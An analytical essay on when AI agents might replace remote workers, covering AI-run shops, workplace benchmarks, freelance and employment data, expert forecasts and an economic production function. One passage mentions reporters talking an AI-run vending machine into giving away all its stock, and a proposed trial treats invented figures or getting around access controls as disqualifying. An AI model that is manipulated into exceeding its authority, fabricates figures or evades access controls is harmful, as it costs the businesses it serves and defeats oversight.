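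Andon Labs blames some of the strange orders on memory. Once an old order no longer fits in the text that the model can take in, Mona acts as if it was never placed. The company's San Francisco shop had a similar problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop's AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy that Luna had written. A test that lasts an afternoon would probably miss this kind of failure.

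The losses are weaker evidence than the mistakes. Plenty of cafés with human managers lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs had no human-managed café for comparison. The same goes for its newest trial, in which three of the strongest models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and it didn't sell anything. Most people would also struggle to make a profit from a new business in just over three days.

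Simulated offices are easier to control than real ones. The ORGWorld benchmark gives an AI agent a nine-hour workday at a mock company that has a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. New tasks can arrive during the day. The agent passes only if it meets all its responsibilities and does nothing prohibited. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of 56 days (69.6%), and that 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

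If each day were independent, an agent with Fable 5.2's pass rate would get through a five-day week without a failed day about 16% of the time. Many good employees also forget something in an average week, so this figure means little without a score for people doing the same days' work.

Another weakness, according to *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, is that the colleagues follow scripts written in advance. Its own tasks include pressure from colleagues. In one, a financial analyst has to finish a board presentation by 16:00, and at 09:45 someone pushes for an early answer. An agent that replies "Most likely yes" fails one of the checks. A benchmark that grades only the finished presentation can't test whether an agent holds back an answer, which is a normal part of an analyst's job.

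### A fair probation test

None of these trials combines a real job, a period of several weeks and a human comparison group. An accounting company could run a trial with all three, because it has many small clients with similar books. It could randomly assign 30 clients to three newly hired bookkeepers and 30 to three copies of an AI agent.

An eight-week test would be reasonable, with only the last four weeks counting. Eight weeks would include two month-ends, so the company could see whether the AI had learned from the first, and would leave time for old instructions to drop out of the AI's memory. The developer shouldn't know in advance which company or clients are involved, for the same reason Ng wants the job kept secret in his test.

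The AI should get the same accounts, files and message history as the new hires, and the same limits. If a new bookkeeper can prepare a payment but needs approval to send more than $1,000, the same rule should apply to the AI. Clients should be free to be slow, vague or difficult, and some may try to trick the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters talked an earlier AI-run vending machine into giving away all its stock. People may treat an AI in ways they wouldn't treat a new colleague, but those incidents should count because an AI bookkeeper would face them in real use too.

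Staff could spend up to 40 hours on set-up, as in the definition proposed earlier. After that, everyone who helps a bookkeeper or an AI should log the time, and the AI should get no more help than the new hires do. The limit matters even when the AI is cheap. If a bookkeeper costs $5,000 a month, the AI costs $500 and a supervisor costs $60 an hour, the AI would save money as long as it needed fewer than 75 extra hours of supervision a month. But 75 hours is nearly half a full-time job, and an AI that needs that much extra supervision should not be called a drop-in worker.

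Managers who don't know who did the work should then judge whether it is acceptable. Suppose each bookkeeper and each copy of the AI finishes 200 pieces of work in the counted month, and 5% of the bookkeepers' work and 10% of the AI's is unacceptable. With one bookkeeper and one copy, the gap is 1.9 standard errors, which could still be chance. With three of each, it is 3.3, which is fairly convincing. The real uncertainty is larger, because people differ and copies of one model tend to share weaknesses.

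The company also needs a rule for stopping the trial early that applies equally to people and AI. Some acts should end the trial at once, such as inventing figures in a tax return or getting around an access control. For ordinary mistakes, the company could stop the trial if 12 of the first 100 pieces of work are unacceptable. A worker with a true error rate of 5% would be stopped by this rule less than once in 200 trials, while one with a rate of 20% would be stopped about 99% of the time.

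A stopped trial has to count as a failure, even if the developer fixes the fault the next day. An AI with a 20% chance of passing each trial has about a 67% chance of passing at least one of five, so a company that allows restarts should report every restart.

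## Looking for the milestone in usage and employment data

Until someone runs a trial like that, most people will look for the milestone in economic statistics. If AI could do most remote jobs and employers were using it that way, all of the figures below should change, although each could also change for other reasons.

| Where to look | What to expect | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance sites | Postings fall in nearly every category, and rates fall towards the cost of running AI | A weak economy, or clients moving to other sites |
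| Occupations that people can do remotely | Employment falls at every age, while hands-on occupations hold up | Offshoring |
| White-collar industries | Output grows while employment falls | Firms shedding surplus staff |
| AI use | People hand over whole jobs and check little | Firms giving AI only the work that needs no checking |

The effects of automation should appear first in data from freelance sites, because a client on Upwork only has to stop posting jobs, while an employer has to dismiss somebody or wait for a resignation.

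### Fewer freelance projects

Clients are posting fewer projects on Upwork. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports counts by the data firm Vollna, which covered more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including writing (32%), IT and networking (27%) and translation (20%). In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%. Entry-level projects, the focus of the headline, were less than 9% of the total in 2025, so the market would still have shrunk by about 18% without them.

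Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting its business in contracts worth $500 or less, a range that includes the median project on the Remote Labor Index. But a lost contract doesn't show that AI could do the freelancer's job. A restaurant owner who makes a poster with ChatGPT instead of hiring a designer still has to decide what to put on it, choose between drafts and fix the mistakes.

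AI is also not the only cause. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork is getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google search, and that the company expects no improvement in the labour market.

Spending records are similarly ambiguous. Live in the Future's *For Every $1 Cut From Freelancers, Companies Spend $0.03 on AI* reports a study by Ramp, a corporate-card company, which found that half of the businesses that used freelance platforms in 2022 had since stopped. For every dollar they cut, they spent three cents on AI. That could mean that AI does the same work for 3% of the price, or that most of the work went to employees or other suppliers, or was no longer done.

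### What freelance clients still pay for

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tried to separate AI's effect on Upwork from everything else that happened on the site. They followed 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They gave each field an exposure score, the share of its tasks that a person could do in half the time or less with a language model, at the same quality. Legal translation scores 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. They then compared the changes in exposed and unexposed fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so anything that affected all fields equally, such as fewer visits from Google, cancels out.

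| Most exposed field compared with an unexposed one | Whole period since ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Weight of self-description, credentials and reputation in predicting contracts | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Weight of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles over the rest | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of expensive freelancers over cheap ones | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

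The 7.0% fall applies only to the extreme case. The average freelancer in the sample is about a third of the way up the exposure scale, where the same estimate implies a fall of about 2%. The estimate measures the change in contracts plus one, because freelancers had no contracts in about half of the quarters and Siddiq and Zhang added one to every count before taking logarithms. For a freelancer with two contracts a quarter, a 7% fall in contracts plus one is 0.21 contracts, or about 10% of their contracts.

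Two features of the design could bias the result in opposite directions. Branding and logo design have an exposure of zero because the scores cover only language models, but The Decoder describes an earlier study in which demand for graphic designers and 3D modellers fell by 17% after image generators appeared. If AI also hurt the comparison group, the true effect is larger than the estimate. The sample also includes only people who had a contract in 2022. If newcomers took work from established freelancers in exposed fields, the study counts that work as lost demand.

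The weights come from a model that predicts each freelancer's contracts from their profile, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. The contributions of these four factors must add up to predicted demand, so they shrink together when demand shrinks. Most of the 7.8% therefore measures the fall in contracts a second time. The weight of price is more informative because it rose while the others fell.

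Siddiq and Zhang's explanation is that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak freelancers, so clients choose the cheaper ones. On this account, AI is not acting as a drop-in remote worker, because a person still does the job and gets paid. If clients could hire an AI for a few dollars, cheap freelancers should be losing contracts as fast as expensive ones.

The most optimistic account comes from two companies with a stake in the findings. OpenAI sells AI that clients might use instead of freelancers, and Upwork needs investors to believe that freelancing has a future. Their joint study, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher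 for AI-related postings than for others in the same field and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours. Clients seem to be buying more work from people at almost the same hourly rate.

This is an association, and clients may be more likely to mention AI when a project is complicated. The comparison also leaves out projects that clients never posted. It does, however, correct an older claim in Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace*, which advertised an hourly premium of more than 40% for AI-related work. Most of that premium probably came from comparing AI developers with people in lower-paid fields.

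### White-collar jobs that firms never filled

RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that actual employment is about 31.9 million, or 4.5% below that trend. The researchers found that the shortfall came mostly from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

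The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend. If growth since 2019 would have been 0.2 percentage points a year slower even without AI, nearly a third of the gap disappears.

The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that AI caused the decline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old. AI agents still failed nearly all of the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, so they can't have been replacing whole employees in 2023, and something else probably started the decline. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The end of the boom explains the fall since 2023 better than it explains the gap, because undoing the extra hiring should only return employment to its old trend.

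Two other findings make AI a more plausible contributor. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed in the wider economy. Output in the main white-collar industries has also kept growing as employment fell, according to Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), so weak demand can't fully explain the job losses. Offshoring could explain some of them, however. If a bank moves an analyst's job from Chicago to Bangalore, the job no longer counts towards US employment, but the bank still gets the analyst's work.

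The newest US figures are some evidence against imminent automation of white-collar jobs, since employers have little reason to advertise jobs that they are about to give to AI. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026, and that finance and insurance (162,000) and professional and business services (108,000) more than accounted for the increase. But this is one month's data, and hiring did not rise with openings. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

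Layoffs were near a historic low, at 1% of jobs a month. Firms can shrink without layoffs, so this doesn't rule out an AI effect, though people often cite it as evidence against one. At October's resignation rate of 2.1% a month, a firm that replaced nobody would be about 22% smaller after a year. The hiring rate is therefore more useful to watch than the layoff rate.

### Young workers and remote hiring

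The best study of young workers uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. The study controlled for shocks to individual firms, so companies cutting back everywhere because of interest rates would not explain the result. The fall was mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting people with it.

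Darling (2026) points out in *The Tinder-ization of the job market* that the decline is relative, so the number of young people in exposed jobs may not have fallen. If 100 young people initially worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, the exposed group could have shrunk to 84 while the other stayed the same, or it could have stayed at 100 while the other grew to 119.

Two details suggest that something other than drop-in remote workers caused the fall. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable, although an AI that could do the whole job would threaten them too. The result also held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded occupations that people can do remotely. This makes offshoring a less likely cause, since it mostly affects remote work, but it also means that the fall extended beyond the jobs the milestone covers. A more likely explanation is that AI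 took over simple tasks that firms used to give to beginners. The data end in September 2025, so they don't cover any later effects of stronger models.

*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025) used job advertisements to compare the firms most exposed to generative AI with a matched group that had similar trends in remote hiring. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed firms cut remote hiring by about 19% relative to the others. This could be an early sign of the milestone, though the data run only to September 2024. Schubert attributes the fall to AI taking the routine tasks and leaving people with decisions that need more guidance from managers, which makes the remaining work harder to do remotely.

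### Studies that find little effect

Companies report that AI has had a small effect on staffing. In a 2026 report for S&P Global, De Lima, Johnston and Malin subtracted the share of firms that had cut staff because of AI from the share that had added staff. The result for the past year was −5 percentage points, with −6 in Britain and +9 in Italy. The measure counts firms rather than jobs, so a company that cuts one clerk counts the same as one that cuts 5,000. This matters because large companies expected a balance of −13 points for the next year, while small ones expected +3.

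De Lima and colleagues also found that 83% of the large companies in a global share index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. Such a broad decline must have causes besides AI.

Workers also report few job losses. In August 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 3% said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% thought AI had helped them get a promotion or similar advancement. A survey like this can't measure how many people would have been hired if AI didn't exist.

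Even 3% of a labour force of 170 million would be about 5 million people, or well over a million a year. That is hard to reconcile with the count Darling cites of 55,000 AI-related layoffs in 2025, about 0.3% of all US layoffs that year. Neither figure is reliable, because employees often don't know why they lost a job and companies choose which reason to announce.

### What people hand over to AI

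Usage data reflects AI's ability more closely, because it records what people trust AI to do. The most relevant figure is the share of tasks that people hand over completely rather than do together with AI. The published figures are old. *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (Axios, June 2025) reported Upwork data in which workers who used AI to assist them outnumbered those who used it to automate work by more than two to one. Anthropic data released that February showed the same trend. Full handover therefore made up less than a third of use on Upwork's measure, with much weaker models than today's.

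De Lima and colleagues found that only 22% of the AI projects in companies' plans for 2026 aim for a system that eventually works without people.

OpenAI's more recent data covers another change, the use of AI to do parts of other people's jobs. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes how such tasks become a regular part of someone's work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026) gives figures from more than 1.5 million work messages that US users sent between April and July 2026. Among about 6,200 workers, tasks from outside their occupation that they had already tried rose from 13.1% to 25.9% of their AI use. Some of this rise is probably automatic, since a task can count as a repeat only after the first use is recorded. A worker who had used AI for such a task one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for the same task the next month, compared with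 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't.

If a marketer uses ChatGPT to write a small program, the company may need fewer programmers even though the AI can't do a programmer's job. Employment in an occupation can therefore fall well before AI can do the jobs in it.

Counting messages also understates how much work people hand over. Suppose an accountant sends 90 quick questions in a week, each saving two minutes, and 10 requests that each start a two-hour task for an agent. Whole tasks make up only 10% of the messages but 87% of the work the AI does. AI companies could publish a more useful figure if they weighted each task by how long it would take a person and recorded how often someone had to correct the result.

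### Working back from jobs to ability

Employment figures alone can't show how close AI is to the milestone, because job losses depend both on what AI can do and on how many employers use it to replace workers. About 16.6 million Americans worked entirely at home in 2025. If AI could do 90% of their jobs, it would be close to the milestone, and 1.5 million jobs would be lost if a tenth of employers used it to replace them. AI that could do only 15% of the jobs would be far from the milestone, but the same number would be lost if 60% of employers used it this way.

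Stable employment is weak evidence that AI can't do the work, because adoption can be slow for reasons that have little to do with ability. In the surveys that De Lima and colleagues used, the share of respondents who completely trust AI models from outside suppliers fell from 24% in 2023 to 16% in 2026, although the models improved greatly. Only 37% of the past year's AI projects were running and delivering value. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds that customers may want to deal with a person and institutions may need someone accountable.

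Layoffs that companies blame on AI can make it look more capable than it is. Amazon, Salesforce and HP have cited AI for job cuts, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*. A company that hired too many people has a reason to blame AI, because doing so makes correcting the mistake look like progress. Others may cut staff to pay for AI, or because they expect it to improve. To infer AI's ability from a layoff, an outsider would need to know whether the work still gets done a year later, who or what does it, and how much time people spend checking it.

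JPMorgan Chase has said that AI let it cut staffing by 30% to 40% in some departments. Claims like this are worth following up, but even if this one is true, the AI may still be unable to do any one job there in full, as in the earlier insurance claims example.

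## How to forecast the date

Forecasters can't date the milestone from employment figures alone, so they extend a trend in AI test scores, estimate how long AI will take to gain the abilities it still lacks, or collect other people's forecasts. Their dates differ by years, sometimes decades.

### Extending the Remote Labor Index

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test made of complete freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Forecasters usually extend the log-odds of such scores, the natural logarithm of passes divided by failures, because a straight line through the scores themselves would eventually pass 100%. When the log-odds rise steadily, the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

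| | Pass rate | Passes per failure | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.026 | −3.66 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 0.188 | −1.67 |
| Halfway | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Nearly all | 90% | 9 | 2.20 |

The log-odds of passing rose by 1.99 in nine months, or about 0.22 a month, so the ratio of passes to failures doubled roughly every three months. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate from July 2026, the pass rate would reach 50% after a further rise of 1.67, which takes 7.6 months, until early 2027. It would reach 90% after 17.5 months, in December 2027.

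This line predicts a score of about 31% for November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A line drawn from October 2025 to November 2026 instead reaches 50% at about the end of 2026 and 90% in September 2027.

The forecast date depends a lot on which model is the last point on the trend line. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 20.8%. A line ending there would reach 90% in early 2028, about five months later than one ending at Fable 5.2.

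### How far to trust the line

The October 2025 score was only six passes out of 240, so luck could have changed it a lot. Six passes are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%. If the July score is held fixed, a line starting at the bottom of that range reaches 90% in the summer of 2027, and one starting at the top reaches it at the end of 2028.

The set-up also changed between the two scores. The July agents had better tools, far more time and money, and a second agent to criticise their work. If those changes alone would have doubled the 2025 score to 5%, better models account only for the rise from 5% to 15.8%. At that rate, the score would reach 90% in October 2028 instead of December 2027. Developers will probably keep improving the set-up, but they can't often repeat a jump as large as the one from one hour per project to 24.

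Using the line also means assuming that scores can approach 100%. A project passes if the work satisfies the brief at least as well as one particular professional's work did. A second freelancer who redid all 240 projects would probably fall short of the first on some of them, so even a very good human might not score 90%.

A larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), gives some support for extending trends. It collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI did on over 6,000 text-based work tasks from O*NET. It found that AI improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen less smoothly. Anthropic's best score went from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2, released ten weeks later. The two patterns could both be real, because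 small gains on many steps can make a lot of whole projects meet the standard for success at about the same time.

The biggest problem is that completing freelance projects isn't the same as doing a whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark for Epoch AI. They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do whole digital professions. A score of 90% in December 2027 would therefore show only that AI could do 90% of the projects by then, and the milestone would come some time later.

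METR's task lengths can be used to make a rough estimate of the date. At the start of 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take people about five hours, succeeding half the time. A working month is about 160 hours, which is five doublings away. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach that length in autumn 2027. Work done through a screen lags software tasks by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so AI would reach month-long tasks of that kind in the second half of 2029. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach them in 2032.

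Those dates assume a 50% success rate, which an employer wouldn't accept from a worker, so they are too early in that respect. They may also be too late, because an AI can often write code to do work that a person does by clicking. The Center for AI Safety found that a model based on task length fitted the Remote Labor Index results poorly.

### Counting what is missing

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would be able to do basically all remote jobs by 2027. He extrapolated from past progress, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of about the same size by 2027. He then identified the three gaps described earlier that could keep such a capable model from working like an employee: onboarding, thinking for a long time, and using a computer.

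This kind of forecast comes true only if every gap closes in time. If each of the three gaps had an 80% chance of closing by the end of 2027, and the chances were independent, there would be a 51% chance that all three close by then (0.8³). Adding reliability as a fourth gap with the same odds lowers this to 41%. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the chances aren't independent, as one advance in training might close several gaps together. But a forecaster who leaves a gap off the list will be too optimistic.

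Kannegieter (2024) published the most detailed early critique, *AI Timelines and National Security*, on the site Lawfare. Kannegieter argued that Aschenbrenner had assumed away several unsolved problems, and that 2027 was too early even if all of them were solvable. More than two years later, some of these objections have held up much better than others.

The claim that language models can't reason has held up worst. Kannegieter's evidence included scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. In September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC. Scores depend on the set-up, but even a much lower score would be hard to reconcile with the idea that models only match patterns from their training data.

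Kannegieter also predicted that false statements would keep models from doing research unsupervised, since an AI that builds on its own fabrications soon has nothing sound left. This has held up in part. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its gaps were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, and were now mostly in taste and judgement. Asked to recreate a famously hard literature course in a fun way, Fable first produced an accurate but joyless website with tests. It could fix such problems in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out. In the tests at Epoch AI, however, GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery, which suggests that models still build on false claims.

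The objection that has held up best is about data. Kannegieter pointed out that nobody has recorded most of the world's expertise, and that some experts couldn't explain what they know. Models can't learn this expertise from any amount of internet data. The objection is mostly about onboarding, because new employees pick up the same knowledge in their first few months.

### Aschenbrenner's three gaps in December 2026

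Thinking for a long time is the problem closest to being solved, at least in software and mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 can carry out loosely specified engineering work for days. Aschenbrenner had estimated that the models of 2024 could think for a few minutes.

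Computer use has improved quickly too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took nearly twice as long per task. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on a later version of the test, but the best model in the same table scored only 53.9% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. The three OSWorld scores include partial credit.

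Agents still lag furthest behind human workers in onboarding. In Epoch AI's trial, Hong and colleagues found that agents did worst on open-ended tasks, including some that required picking up a pattern from examples. None of that work would have been accepted from a human employee without revision. Agents also showed little sign of improving with practice in the *Continual Learning Exam*.

Mollick's attempt to start a business shows how much human help is still needed outside coding. He told Fable to make at least $20,000 in a year and to take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues. Mollick stopped it before launch. He thought he could make a real attempt at the business if a person put in a few hours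 a week. If that means three hours a week, it comes to 13 hours a month, or 39 times the limit he had set.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year left. The weaker version, an agent that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker at a software company, may well come true. Latent Space, whose reviewers had early access to GPT-6 Astra, already calls it a fully capable AI engineer. The stronger version, which covers basically every remote job, will probably fail, since no model had met Epoch AI's standard for an employee by November 2026. Models also haven't automated the work of an AI researcher, which was Aschenbrenner's own test. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

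### The case for later dates

Cotra said on 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she expects AI to beat every human expert at remote computer tasks "probably in the early 2030s". That bar is far higher than the remote-work milestone, so her date for the milestone should be earlier. But on the panel that discussed AGI by 2030, she was in the minority who didn't raise their hands, because her timelines were somewhat longer.

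In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Cotra gave a median of 13 years, or 2036, for AI able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Kokotajlo said four years, or 2027, and Erdil said 40 years, or 2063. Cotra has since moved her forecast several years earlier, even though her new milestone is harder to meet.

The best reason to take a date like Erdil's seriously is that nobody has a complete list of what AI lacks. Aschenbrenner's 2024 list had three items, and reliability and learning from practice now seem at least as important as computer use. If five more gaps emerge, each only after the last is closed, and each takes three years to close, the milestone arrives in 2041. Forecasts of full automation have long tended to be too early, for much the same reason.

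But Erdil gave that answer two years before the first Remote Labor Index results, and progress since then has been faster than a 40-year median would suggest, so his forecast is now mainly useful as history. The same is true of an older survey of AI researchers that Kannegieter cited in 2024. Its respondents gave even odds that complex knowledge work such as AI research would be automated by 2060, but did not give even odds for all labour until the 2100s. Kannegieter noted that AGI in 2037, a decade later than Aschenbrenner's date, would still be much earlier than those averages.

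| When made | Who | What they forecast | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | 2027 (median) |
| 2023 | Cotra | The same | 2036 (median) |
| 2023 | Erdil | The same | 2063 (median) |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | AI can do basically all remote jobs | By 2027 |
| December 2024 | Traders on Manifold | Something roughly like Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker exists | 61% by the end of 2027 |
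| June 2025 | Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Ho | AI can do all of his job at Epoch AI | A handful of years after 2027–2029 |
| 2026 | Cotra | AI beats every expert at remote computer tasks | Probably the early 2030s |

### Asking many people

Combining many people's forecasts can cancel out individual mistakes, but this helps only if they are forecasting the right event. Few questions with many forecasters are directly about when AI will be able to do remote jobs, so most of the available forecasts are for related milestones.

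Traders on Manifold are forecasting the best Remote Labor Index score by the end of 2026. In February 2026, they put the chance of a score below 30% at about one half, and the chance of 40% or more at about one third. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is somewhat higher than they expected. The market counts only official results from the benchmark's makers, and only if the AI costs no more than a person would have. Even a perfect forecast of the score would leave forecasters to work out how success on projects translates into automation of jobs.

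The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a large panel of experts about AI. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, which copies one of the survey's questions, the panel forecast before November 2025 that generative AI would assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Manifold traders' forecast for 2030 was slightly higher, with a median between 20% and 25%.

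The share of work hours in which people use AI is a poor measure of how many jobs AI can do, because it can fall as the milestone gets closer. Suppose people work 100 hours and use AI in 30 of them. If AI then takes over 20 of those 30 hours completely, people work 80 hours and use AI in 10, so the share falls from 30% to 12.5%.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. A forecast about research mathematics can't be turned into a date for remote jobs, but it gives some idea of the panel's outlook. The great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation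 in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a single median date from the panel would hide both.

Employment forecasts are an even less direct guide to the date. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that total US employment would change by +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035. These forecasts are compatible with expecting the milestone before 2035, because only about 10% of US workers are fully remote. If AI replaced half of those workers and half of the people replaced found other work, total employment would fall by about 2.5%.

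### Combining the estimates

Dates from different methods shouldn't be averaged directly. If one method gives 2028 and another gives 2060, the average is 2044, which may be an unlikely year under both. It is better to choose one definition of the milestone, use each method to estimate the chance of meeting it by each of several dates, and average the chances for each date.

The table does this for the 50-job test proposed earlier, in which AI has to match the median worker for a month in at least 45 of 50 jobs. The chances are rough judgements. The first row starts from a score of 90% on the Remote Labor Index around the end of 2027 and adds a few years for the step from projects to month-long jobs. The second assumes that the onboarding gap takes longer to close than the others. The third gives some weight to the full range of forecasts, from Kokotajlo's to Erdil's.

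| Method | Weight | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending test scores | 40% | 10% | 65% | 90% |
| Counting missing abilities | 40% | 5% | 45% | 80% |
| Other people's forecasts | 20% | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| **Weighted average** | | **8%** | **51%** | **82%** |

By this method, the chance reaches 50% at about the end of 2030. Other people's forecasts get the lowest weight because the forecasters have mostly seen the same test scores, and giving their views full weight would count those scores twice. The result depends much more on the entries than on the weights. With equal weights, the chance by the end of 2030 is 48%. Someone who expected several undiscovered gaps might lower the 2030 column to 40%, 20% and 20%, which would reduce the weighted average to 28%.

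These are the chances that AI will be able to do the work. Employers would take longer to hand it over to AI, so anyone forecasting job losses has to add a delay.

### What should change the estimate

A new result should raise the estimate only if it is more likely when the milestone is close than when it is far off. Suppose an AI passes the eight-week bookkeeping trial described earlier by the end of 2027. A forecaster might give this a 60% chance if the milestone will come by 2030, and a 15% chance if it won't. The result is four times as likely in the first case, so a pass would raise a 50% estimate to 80%. If the trial took place and the AI failed, the estimate would fall to 32%.

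Announcements from AI companies should change the forecast very little. Latent Space reported that when GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. A company would be tempted to say this about an impressive new model whether the remote-work milestone was one year away or ten.

Some cheaper tests would also help. Running the 2025 agents in the 2026 set-up would show how much of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from better models. Epoch AI could report how many of its own tasks AI finishes to an employee's standard, as well as the average score. If a second attempt on the *Continual Learning Exam* began to add 20 or 30 percentage points instead of about five, the onboarding gap would be closing, and a forecaster should move the date earlier even if the headline scores had barely changed.

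On the Remote Labor Index, extending the trend line from October 2025 to July 2026 gives a best score of about 73% in July 2027, and extending the line that ends with Fable 5.2 gives about 84%. If the best score is still below 50% by then, progress has slowed sharply, and the dates in the first row of the table should be a year or more later.

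## How to estimate the economic effect

Even if we knew exactly when the milestone would arrive, we would not know how much richer it would make the economy. Published estimates range from about 20% to about 300-fold, although they are based on very similar equations. Economists disagree mostly about how far unlimited remote work could substitute for a fixed amount of other work.

A restaurant might have one person who does the bookings, accounts and advertising on a laptop and four people who cook and serve. If AI does the laptop work, and far more of it, the restaurant can fill every table. After that, more advertising is useless because the cooks can't make more meals. The owner could still grow by selling recipes or online cookery lessons, which need fewer cooks per customer. The economic effect of the milestone depends on how often such a switch is possible across the whole economy.

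### The production function

Economists describe the problem with a production function, an equation that turns amounts of work into an amount of output. Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI uses this one:

Y = A[aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r)

- Y is total output.
- R is the amount of remote work, whether people or AI do it.
- N is the amount of all other work.
- a is the weight of remote work. If R and N both start at 1, it equals remote work's initial share of income.
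- A is general productivity, which stays at 1 here.
- r sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

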